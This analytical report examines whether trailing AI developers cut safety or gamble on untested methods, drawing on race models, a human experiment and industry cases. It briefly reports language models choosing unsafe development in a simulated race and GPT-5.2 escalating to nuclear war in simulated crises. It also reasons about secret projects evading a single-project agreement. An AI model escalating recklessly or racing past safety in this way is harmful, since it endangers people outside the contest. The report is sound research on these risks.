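Suppose a state is 0.5 behind a leader that takes every precaution, and considers the leader's victory as bad as a disaster. It can draw level by cutting its safety from 1 to 0.5. If m is 1, this raises its chance of winning from 38% to 50%, but half of its wins would be disasters. Its chance of winning without a disaster falls to 25%, so it should keep its safety high. If m is 10, the same cut raises its chance of winning without a disaster from under 1% to 25%.

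A laggard has less reason to cut safety when luck matters more, because it already has a fair chance of winning. In this model, states cannot change how much luck matters. If a laggard could make luck matter more, perhaps by trying a more uncertain method, it would be seeking variance and might then have less need to cut corners.

Learning the size of the gap can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states compete less if they discover that they are far apart. A state 1.5 behind would still be 0.5 behind after giving up all its safety, so the leader has little to fear from it. But if they discover that they are close, both cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless the race is highly decisive. In their model, the race is also more dangerous when the eventual loser's technology can cause a disaster, because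 each state would rather leave prevention to the other.

### Does a laggard add to the danger?

In some models, a laggard adds no danger while it remains behind. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who choose how tightly to restrict a technology they will use against one another. Looser restrictions make a player stronger, and the probability of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted version. A more careful player can therefore loosen its restrictions to match the most reckless player's without adding to the danger. As a result, all players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends on whoever values victory most.

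This happens even if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would harm each player ten times as much as winning would benefit them. The table gives the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, calculated from Polborn's formula.

| Chance of beating one rival by being 10% less restricted | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
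| 95% | 42% | 32% |

In this model, the danger is greatest with two players, because a small cut in safety is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals. All players start with equal technology, so one can fall behind only by being more careful. It then lowers its safety to the level of the most reckless player, but no further.

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh make the same assumption about danger in two models of AI firms. In the first, *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Only the more advanced firm's technology affects the risk of disaster. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the percentage gain in its profits from another month of progress falls below that month's chance of disaster. If each takes long enough to find out that the other has stopped,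 both may race until disaster strikes. A firm falls behind only by stopping first, so each would prefer to stop second.

The second model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), has a genuine laggard. The paper responds to a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. In the model, each firm chooses any speed from a complete pause to a maximum, and safety research advances steadily at less than that maximum. When the leader's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk losing all their future profits.

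In the equilibrium where the firms restrain themselves, the laggard still develops at full speed until it catches up. Its progress adds no danger while it is behind, and it earns more as it improves. The leader may pause to let its rival and safety research draw closer. If the laggard also slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to pause.

Whether the firms can reach this equilibrium depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. Racing is then the only equilibrium if the average danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, is below 0.5 in the model's units. Above 1, restraint is an equilibrium but racing by both firms is not. Between 0.5 and 1, either can happen, and the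 leader's choice depends on what it expects the laggard to do after drawing level. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival that will never stop earns 1.5% less than it would by racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals see a firm's new capabilities only after six months, and doing safety research halves the speed of development, a firm that secretly races can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed development before anyone responds.

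Stafford and colleagues find that a capable laggard can be the most dangerous competitor, while in these other models it adds no danger until it catches up. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what makes a technology dangerous. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the danger depends on how well a state understands what it deploys, and in the others it depends on how advanced or unrestricted the leading system is. Both seem relevant to AI. A weaker, barely tested AI system could help someone make a weapon even if a more capable and better-protected one already existed, but losing control of the most capable system might do much more damage.

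### Each developer's share of the harm

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster labs go because each counts only part of the danger it creates. With three equal labs, each counts a third of the extra hazard from its own speed. In the main example, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

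These numbers describe a scenario, and the 75% is an assumption. The comparison between the two causes of racing is more useful. When Gan removes the causes in each order and averages the results, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk, and the labs' failure to count harm to one another accounts for the rest. The contest's share falls to 44% if the assumed probability is 25% instead of 75%. So even a lab that bore all the harm from the danger it created would still have a strong reason to race.

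*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Quitting therefore saves a laggard only the cost of competing, whereas a laggard in Liu's model can limit its losses by quitting.

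More firms make this race more dangerous because they shift a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed. Polborn earlier found that two players are the worst case, but in that model loosening restrictions uses no resources and players have no budget to divide. The effect of an extra laggard on safety therefore depends on whether it brings new resources or takes them from existing firms.

A laggard can also gain by waiting for others to take the risk. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay entering the market to learn from their rivals' experiments. But the advantage of moving first can make firms deploy too early, which is more likely when their technologies are similar.

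### Gambling on a method

Most of these models leave out the kind of gamble described in earlier sections. The table shows what a competitor can choose in each model, and whether it can choose a wider spread of results in the race itself.

| Model | What a competitor chooses | Can it seek variance? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to give up for a higher score | No |
| Stafford and colleagues | When to deploy, and how advanced a version | Partly |
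| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How much safety to give up for better performance | No, the technology determines the role of luck |
| Polborn | How tightly to restrict the technology | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh (both models) | When to stop, or how fast to develop | No, progress is predictable |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | No |
| Gan | How much computing power to spend on capability research | No |

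The laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* comes closest to throwing a Hail Mary. It accepts a large chance of disaster for a small chance of winning, and would choose a safer course if it drew level. But it takes this risk by deploying a technology it doesn't yet understand, which is also a way of cutting corners. In the model, it cannot choose a research method that will probably fail but might put it far ahead.

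This omission matters because the two gambles can cause harm in different ways. A hasty deployment can cause a disaster without helping the laggard win. An untested training method is dangerous mainly if it succeeds, because a failure usually only produces a weak model.

Suppose a laggard is certain to lose unless it tries a new method, which has a 2% chance of putting it in front. If the method succeeds, the resulting system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. With an enmity of 1 and the same payoffs as in the first illustration, the laggard's expected payoff is −0.97 if it tries the method and −1 if it doesn't, so it gambles. It refused a 2% chance of winning when the gamble itself carried a 10% risk of disaster.

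A smaller chance of success would not deter the laggard from trying the untested method, because the risk of disaster shrinks in the same proportion. Even with no enmity, the laggard would try it as long as a successful system had less than a one-in-three chance of causing a disaster. A laggard may give up on hasty deployment if it is too far behind the leader, but in this example only the cost of the research could make it give up on an untested method.

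## What happens when people and language models play a simulated AI race?

The formal models assume that competitors work out their best strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a similar race. Despite the title, its evidence that laggards took more risk is weak, and the risk they could take was more like cutting corners than making a long-shot gamble.

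### The rules of the race

The game's rules come from a formal model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Domingos and Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs, each running a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

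Each round also paid a small sum, in units worth 2 pence. The table shows what a player earned.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players received 50 each. The winner, or both players after a tie, then faced a chance of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race.

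The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

### What the players did

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, to affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time.

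Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model. Its players chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, although a chart caption in the paper gives the opposite direction. The lower risk may not be the only reason, because this group also played later than the others and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group.

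After their predictions failed, Domingos and Han ran exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people to estimate how the previous round and the gap between the players affected the odds of choosing Unsafe. The findings about rivals and race position come from these analyses, which are more likely than planned tests to pick up chance patterns.

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after both had chosen Safe would have had about a 65% chance if the rival had chosen Unsafe instead. But this estimate was less than half as large, and no longer clearly different from zero, in the type of analysis that Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often throughout. Part of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

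### Did being behind matter?

In both full models, the coefficient on being ahead is negative, meaning that players chose Unsafe less often when they were ahead than when they were behind. The evidence for this is stronger in the model that includes a player's first move, where the coefficient is −0.296 (p = 0.048), than in the model that leaves it out, where the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113). The p-value is the chance of finding an effect at least this large if position made no difference.

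These two figures apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. After other moves, we have to add the interaction terms, which measure how much those moves change the effect of position. The term for a player's own Unsafe move is 0.466, large enough to reverse the effect. The table gives the totals for the model that includes the first move.

| Previous round | Coefficient on being one step ahead | A 50% chance of choosing Unsafe becomes |
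|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

So once a player has just chosen Unsafe, being ahead no longer makes them less likely to choose it again. If anything, it makes them more likely to. Domingos and Han do not report whether the positive totals differ reliably from zero, so this is not good evidence that leaders take more risk. But it does mean the finding in the title holds at most in some situations. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall. If the two players' choices were unrelated, both would choose Safe in only about 17% of rounds, but the true figure is probably higher because players tend to match each other.

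In simpler models that estimate a single effect of position across all situations, the coefficient on being ahead is slightly positive (0.065 or 0.106), but neither estimate is statistically significant.

These estimates could also hide a real tendency for players to choose Unsafe when they fall behind. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so people who habitually choose Unsafe tend to become leaders, and winners did choose Unsafe more often than losers. Separating the effect of position from that of habit would require placing players ahead or behind at random. Domingos and Han acknowledge that their results are associations and do not show that one round's events caused the next round's choices.

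The analysis also assumes that each extra step in the gap has the same effect, so it can't show whether players cut the most corners when the race was close, as the six-week delay in the earlier AI developer example would suggest.

### A losing player has nothing to lose

Even a strong effect of position would be hard to interpret, because only winners and tied players face the setback draw. A player who expects to lose can therefore choose Unsafe without risking anything and earn 1.4 units more per round.

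Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and one player is certain to win. Each Unsafe choice adds 10 percentage points to the winner's chance of a setback. If the winner would otherwise collect about 110 units, one more Unsafe choice reduces that by about 11 units on average and adds only 1.4 in round earnings. The winner should therefore choose Safe and the loser should choose Unsafe, although neither can change the result. An observer would see the trailing player choose Unsafe more often than the leader and might wrongly conclude that it was trying to catch up.

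When the maximum risk is 10%, this difference in incentives almost disappears, because the winner gives up only about 1.2 units by making the extra Unsafe choice. If the setback rule explains the effect of position, that effect should be weaker in the 10% group, but the main regressions do not estimate it separately for each group.

At the highest risk level, players may do better by staying behind. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe from then on. The second player finishes half a step behind. In a nine-round race, that player keeps 16.6 units for certain, while the winner has a 90% chance of losing everything and gets only 11.8 on average. With a maximum risk of 60%, the winner gets 47.4 on average, so winning is better than staying behind.

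The other problem is that Unsafe always moves a player half a step further than Safe, so it does not make progress more variable. A player one step behind can draw level in two rounds by choosing Unsafe if the leader chooses Safe both times, but cannot catch up if the leader also chooses Unsafe. The length of the race is random, but neither player can change it. A setback takes away the winner's money without giving the rival the win.

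In this report's terms, Unsafe is corner-cutting with a private risk. The experiment gives weak evidence that people cut more corners when they are behind, and it cannot show whether they would choose a method with a wider spread of results. Some earlier experiments did offer that choice. In a 2014 study by Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler, as described in *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards*, trailing investors preferred positively skewed assets, which offer a small chance of an unusually large gain.

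Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to copy strategies that earn more. Each player's strategy was to always play Safe, always play Unsafe, or start with one of the two and then copy the rival's last move. When players strongly favor copying successful strategies, the simulation predicts Unsafe play about 99% of the time at the lowest risk level, 98% at the middle level and 2% at the highest. Real players' rate of Unsafe play varied much less across risk levels, and the simulation fits them best when success hardly affects which strategies spread. None of the strategies responds directly to the size of the gap between players, so the simulation doesn't separately test whether falling behind matters.

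### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a larger team that included Domingos and Han ran the race with language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 of the human players with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played two-player races against copies of itself under the same rules, producing 60 sequences of choices per model.

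Pham and colleagues argue that a model can return a valid move without understanding the game, so they first asked a model 685 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. The table shows how often it was right.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
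| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The audited model, Qwen2.5-7B, knew the rules but often lost track of the race, including the information it needed to tell whether it was behind. It is a small, older open model that was not one of the seven, so the audit shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how well the seven models understood the game.

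Qwen's choices also changed with how the game was presented. Qwen played Unsafe 61% of the time when a card set out the immediate consequences of each move, up from 52%, though the margins of error overlap. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story around the game affected the model's choices only when P meant Safe.

Better understanding might not be enough to fix this. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), five newer or larger models played a different game, in which six players contribute to a common fund to avoid a possible catastrophe. Several models identified which strategy earned more at each level of risk but barely changed their contributions. One of the five, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was also one of the seven models in the AI race.

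### How the models responded to being behind

To see what each player's choices depended on, Pham and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict the next move from five facts, including the gap and the rival's last move. The table shows how much each of these two facts contributed to the predictions, and the program's accuracy, averaged over Safe and Unsafe moves so that guessing scores 50%.

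| Player | Unsafe moves in rounds 1–5 | Weight on the gap | Weight on the rival's last move | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 14% | 48% | 54% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 44% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 33% | 7% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 23% | 15% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 13% | 7% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 27% | 34% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 0% | 43% | 100% |
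| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 4% | 51% | 92% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but in a different pattern. The weights do not show whether being behind made a player more or less likely to choose Unsafe, and some of them mean little. GPT-5-nano seems to respond most to the gap, but the program predicted its moves no better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, so its rival's last move is mainly a sign of the risk level they were playing at.

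Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using only the two OpenAI models. In some of these races, the prompt described how willing the company's executive was to take risks. The next table shows how often the models chose Unsafe in each position.

| Model and description of the executive | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
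| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano, moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 86% |

Without a description of an executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, while GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on its position. With a moderate or risk-seeking executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues think this probably happened because players that often choose Unsafe move into the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

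The pattern without a description may also be misleading. When every player chooses Safe, they stay tied and all count as leaders. Players can fall behind only in races where somebody has chosen Unsafe, and Unsafe play may be more common in those races for other reasons, such as a different level of risk. GPT-5-nano could therefore choose Unsafe more often when behind even if its position didn't affect its choices.

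Players in the AI race did not know which round would be the last, and a deadline might produce a stronger reaction. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 escalated sharply when a deadline made its defeat certain, in one case to all-out nuclear war. That looks more like a desperate gamble than choosing Unsafe does, although a few extreme games are not enough to show a general tendency.

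### If a developer asked a model for advice

Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested. They ran few races with more players, and adding a player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the study cannot isolate the effect of having more rivals. Like the human experiment, the study leaves out harm to anyone but the risk-taker.

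The models played as companies rather than advising them, and Pham and colleagues warn against treating a model's Safe and Unsafe choices as a measure of its general safety. But the results give a developer some reason to be careful if it uses AI agents to help plan its strategy. Across the seven models tested with the full range of descriptions, changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. If advice is as sensitive to wording as play was, a trailing developer's choice of model and prompt could affect the recommendation more than how far behind the developer is.

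## Have trailing AI developers gambled on untested methods?

Trailing AI developers have mostly tried to catch up by spending more on the methods the leaders already use. Among the main cases of 2025 and 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI made the clearest bet on an unproven method, and it tried the method on a smaller model first. But developers rarely publicise experiments that don't work, so outsiders could easily miss a failed gamble.

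### Who was behind?

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines results in coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score. The table shows how many points behind the leader each developer's best model was on two dates. The July figures come from the firm's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

| Developer | 17 July 2026 | 27 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
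| Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 |
| Moonshot AI | 3 | 12 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 6 | 8 or more |
| Meta | 9 | 8 or more |
| Google | 10 or more | 8 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the firm changed its tests in between. Moonshot is an open-weight developer, meaning anyone can download its models. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the index and 12 points behind on the October version. The new version relies more on private questions, which developers cannot prepare for, but it also includes different and harder tasks, so it is unclear why the gap is larger.

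An earlier revision had an even larger effect on xAI. In April, Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) gave that model a score of 53. In July, Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put Grok 4.5 16 points above Grok 4.3, which implies that Grok 4.3 scored 38 on the new scale.

Positions also change quickly. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google behind Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.AI. Google's best model was in tenth place, according to Fortune (2026). Two months later, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 60 points, one ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

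The gap is also hard to measure in time. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its own index. It also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier may have moved faster in 2026, or the difference may come from the method. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare a laggard with the frontier model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth trend line, and each gives a different answer.

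A developer can trail on one measure and be among the leaders on another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026, xAI was second, and only 22 points separated first place from fourth. A gap of 22 points means people would prefer the first-place model's answer to the fourth-place model's about 53% of the time.

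### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta fell behind when its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), Meta responded by reorganising its AI work, investing $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hiring Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a system rebuilt "from first principles", but it reports only conventional methods. Meta trained larger base models in a gigawatt-scale data centre and improved them with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. The company calls this "predictable, rigorous scaling". However, any company has reason to describe a success as planned, and Meta may have used unusual techniques that it does not mention.

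Meta's investment in Scale AI was a gamble in the sense that it staked a lot of money on a new team, but a large stake does not necessarily widen the range of possible results. Keeping the old organisation was also risky, because it had already produced a disappointing model, Llama 4.

Meta also employed a famous advocate of a different method, its chief AI scientist Yann LeCun. He had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and he favoured "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change. Meta could have tried to differ from its rivals by backing his method, but it invested in language models, and LeCun left around the end of 2025 to found a start-up.

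Elon Musk's xAI also relied on resources. Musk merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, and agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. By August, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's models. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributes the next model's improvement to a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks.

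The company released four models between the end of April and late September. A developer that moves in small steps can correct a mistake in the next release, an option it wouldn't have with a Hail Mary, which depends on one attempt. Musk had predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". In the company's own comparison with one OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7 came first in two of seven tests and was behind Claude Fable 5.1 in four.

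Musk also said that Grok 4.7 would train on a large amount of SpaceX data. This is closer to choosing a different method from the leader, because data that no rival has could make a laggard's results less correlated with everyone else's. But using the data does not require an untested training method, and the data could also help a developer that was already ahead.

### Moonshot's new optimiser

Moonshot's technical report on its Kimi K2 model (2025) describes a departure from standard practice. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, according to a rule called an optimiser. Most developers of large language models used a version of an optimiser called Adam. Moonshot trained K2, which has a trillion parameters, with Muon, a newer optimiser that researchers had originally tested on much smaller models.

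Before training its large model, K2, Moonshot used Muon to train one with 16 billion parameters, and reported that Muon needed only about half as much computation as Adam for the same performance. At larger scales, it found that some of the model's internal values could grow out of control and destabilise training. After adding a step to limit those values, it trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) without the sudden jumps in error that can ruin a run.

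Moonshot took a technical risk, but it had good evidence that Muon would be better on average. In Liu's model, only a laggard would choose a method that is worse on average, and Muon doesn't seem to have been worse.

The choice fits Andrews's explanation better. In his model, a laggard switches methods when the standard one becomes too expensive, and Chinese developers have less money and more trouble obtaining advanced chips. The Next Web (2026) cites a 23-to-1 difference in AI spending between the United States and China but cautions that the ratio may exaggerate the gap. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had already matched leading American models with limited resources in January 2025.

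A year after K2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was well behind the leader overall in October but had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's nine tests. Moonshot publishes its models and describes many of its methods, so rivals can adopt whatever works. This suggests that Moonshot wanted efficiency more than it wanted to be different from its rivals.

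### Start-ups with a new approach

Start-ups provide better examples of unproven methods, but it is less clear that they chose those methods because they had fallen behind. LeCun's company is betting on world models, which the leading developers do not use for their main products. The company never pursued the standard approach, so it did not switch after losing ground. LeCun believed in world models long before the company existed, and its investors may see it as one long shot among many safer investments.

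Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, tried something less radical in November 2026, when it released Inkling 2 Mini, a "looped transformer". An ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, passes text through a series of layers once. A looped one reuses some layers several times, so a small model can do more computation. Researchers had studied versions of this idea since at least 2018, but commercial models did not usually use it.

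Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20, when the best models scored around 60. No model that used as few parameters at a time scored higher. The start-up was therefore competing on efficiency rather than trying to overtake the leaders with this model. Trying an unusual design on a small model is also a small risk, since a failure wastes little computing power.

Some trailing developers stop competing at the frontier instead of gambling. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection switched to selling services to businesses. In most models of R&D races, a firm that quits gets nothing. But a start-up with good researchers may be able to sell their skills to a larger company, which makes quitting more attractive than those models imply and gambling less attractive.

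These cases probably understate how much laggards gamble, because survivorship bias is a problem here too. A developer that tries a new method, gets a weak model and returns to the standard recipe may only look slow. Google's chief executive said its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026, but it had still not been released in September. A failed experiment, prolonged testing or the departure of senior researchers could cause such a delay, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

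### How well does the industry fit the models?

A trailing competitor has the strongest reason to gamble when only first place earns money, but AI developers currently also sell lower-scoring models that cost less. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the index but cost $1.04 per task instead of $2.75. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scored six points less than Fable 5 and cost $0.31. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points less than Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost.

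A trailing developer can attract customers by charging less. xAI cut its input price by about 40% and its output price by about 60% when it launched Grok 4.3. The investment strategist Sonali Basak told Axios that a company does not need the best and most expensive model to succeed. In Cabral and Anderson's model, a laggard that earns a good income has something to lose, so it should play safe until the gap with the leader becomes large.

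Low prices could also have the opposite effect. If several developers with similar models compete so hard that none makes a profit, each might gamble to try to escape the price war, as evenly matched firms can in Cabral and Anderson's model. We can't tell from list prices whether developers make a profit, so we don't know which case applies.

Some developers believe that the first company to build AI far beyond human ability will gain an overwhelming advantage. A developer confident of this might sacrifice current sales for a small chance of getting there first. Fear of losing customers would then restrain it less than one would expect from the current market.

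#### Rivals and visibility

Six developers had models above 50 points in July, and the top three models came from three different companies. With so many close rivals, a leader also has reason to take risks. Suppose a leader is half a standard deviation ahead of five tied rivals that all take full risk. In a contest like the one Chen and colleagues model, it wins 16% of the time if it takes no risk and 29% if it takes full risk too. So an unusual method is poor evidence that a trailing developer is desperate, unless leaders use such methods less.

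Developers can see roughly where they stand from public tests, but those tests cover only models that outsiders can use. Axios reported in August that the leading companies had stronger unreleased models, including some they considered too sensitive for the public. A trailing developer might therefore think it has nearly caught up when it has only matched the leader's older models, and it would then probably see less need to gamble.

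#### Copying the leader

A trailing AI developer can imitate its rivals instead of gambling on untested methods, an option that many of the theoretical models leave out. It can study released models, read published research and hire people who know how a rival works. It can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, although many developers' terms forbid using their models to build competing ones.

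Suppose a trailing developer can reliably stay four months behind the leader by copying, and earn 4 units of income a year. An untested method has a 10% chance of putting it in front, where it would earn 10, and otherwise leaves it so far behind that it earns 1. The gamble would earn only 1.9 on average, less than half as much as copying. The leader's income would have to exceed 31, almost eight times the imitator's, before the gamble earned more on average.

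Copying is much less useful to a developer that cares only about being first. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Imitation could produce that pattern by keeping a trailing developer close without letting it overtake, but the shortage of money and chips could also produce it.

Leaders can also make copying harder by keeping their best models private. Imitators then have less to learn from and may fall further behind, which could make gambling on an untested method more attractive even if nothing else about the market changed.

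#### The price of failure

The cost of a failed training run varies greatly. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a CNBC report that Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version of K2, cost $4.6 million to train, though CNBC could not verify the figure. Such a figure may leave out salaries and earlier experiments. Even so, a developer that can train a strong model for a few million dollars can afford several failures.

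A run that occupies a huge data centre is more expensive. If the data centre costs $40 billion and lasts five years, three months of its time costs $2 billion. If the run fails, the company also loses three months in which it could have trained a conventional model. A trailing developer with one such data centre has more reason to be careful than one that can try many small runs.

Large companies can survive the financial loss from a failed training run. Meta paid for its recovery from Llama 4 with profits from its main business, but a start-up has no such profits to draw on. A start-up with enough money for only one large run might have to close if that run fails. This gives it a reason to avoid risky methods, though it has little reason to avoid them if it expects to close anyway.

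If a training run succeeds but the model is dangerous, people outside the company may bear most of the harm. That harm is harder to limit with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies or force users to install new safeguards.

Small trials also make a gamble less risky than it appears. Moonshot's trial of Muon on a 16-billion-parameter model gave it a good idea of whether the method would work before it committed to a much larger run. A football team cannot test its last throw beforehand. Developers are really gambling when they use methods that behave differently at scale, because small trials are least reliable for those methods.

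### Governments and hidden projects

The cases so far all involve companies that sell their products openly. A trailing developer backed by a government could behave differently, and so could a secret project that breaks an agreement allowing only one authorised project to develop advanced AI. There is no public example of such a secret project, so the comparison below is based on reasoning from the models.

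| | Company | Government-backed project | Secret project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What second place is worth | Sales, especially at a low price | Military and economic value | Little, unless the project can use its AI secretly |
| Can it copy the leader? | Yes, from products, papers and new staff | Yes, and spies may help | Only if the leader publishes its methods or someone leaks or steals them |
| Can it spend more? | Until investors or the parent company refuse | For as long as the government is willing | Not much, because large data centres are hard to hide |
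| What does failure cost? | Money and time | Money and time | Money, time and perhaps discovery |

A government can keep a project going long after a company would have quit, so it may have to fall very far behind before it drops out. It may also fear a rival government's victory more than a company fears losing customers, and so accept a larger risk of disaster. But if a government can catch up by buying more chips, copying its rival and waiting, it has less reason to gamble, unless it expects the rival to gain a decisive advantage soon.

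The secret project fits the Hail Mary theory best. It is far behind, gains nothing from finishing second and cannot openly build the data centres that the standard method requires. A method that needs much less computing power might be its only realistic chance, even if that method will probably fail.

The authorised project's speed would matter a lot. Suppose the secret project is three years of normal progress behind. The authorised project moves at a quarter of normal speed to leave time for safety work, and the secret project moves at half of normal speed because its computers are limited. The secret project would then catch up in 12 years without gambling. If it instead tried one long shot a year, each with an independent 5% chance of putting it in front, it would have a 46% chance of getting in front within the same 12 years.

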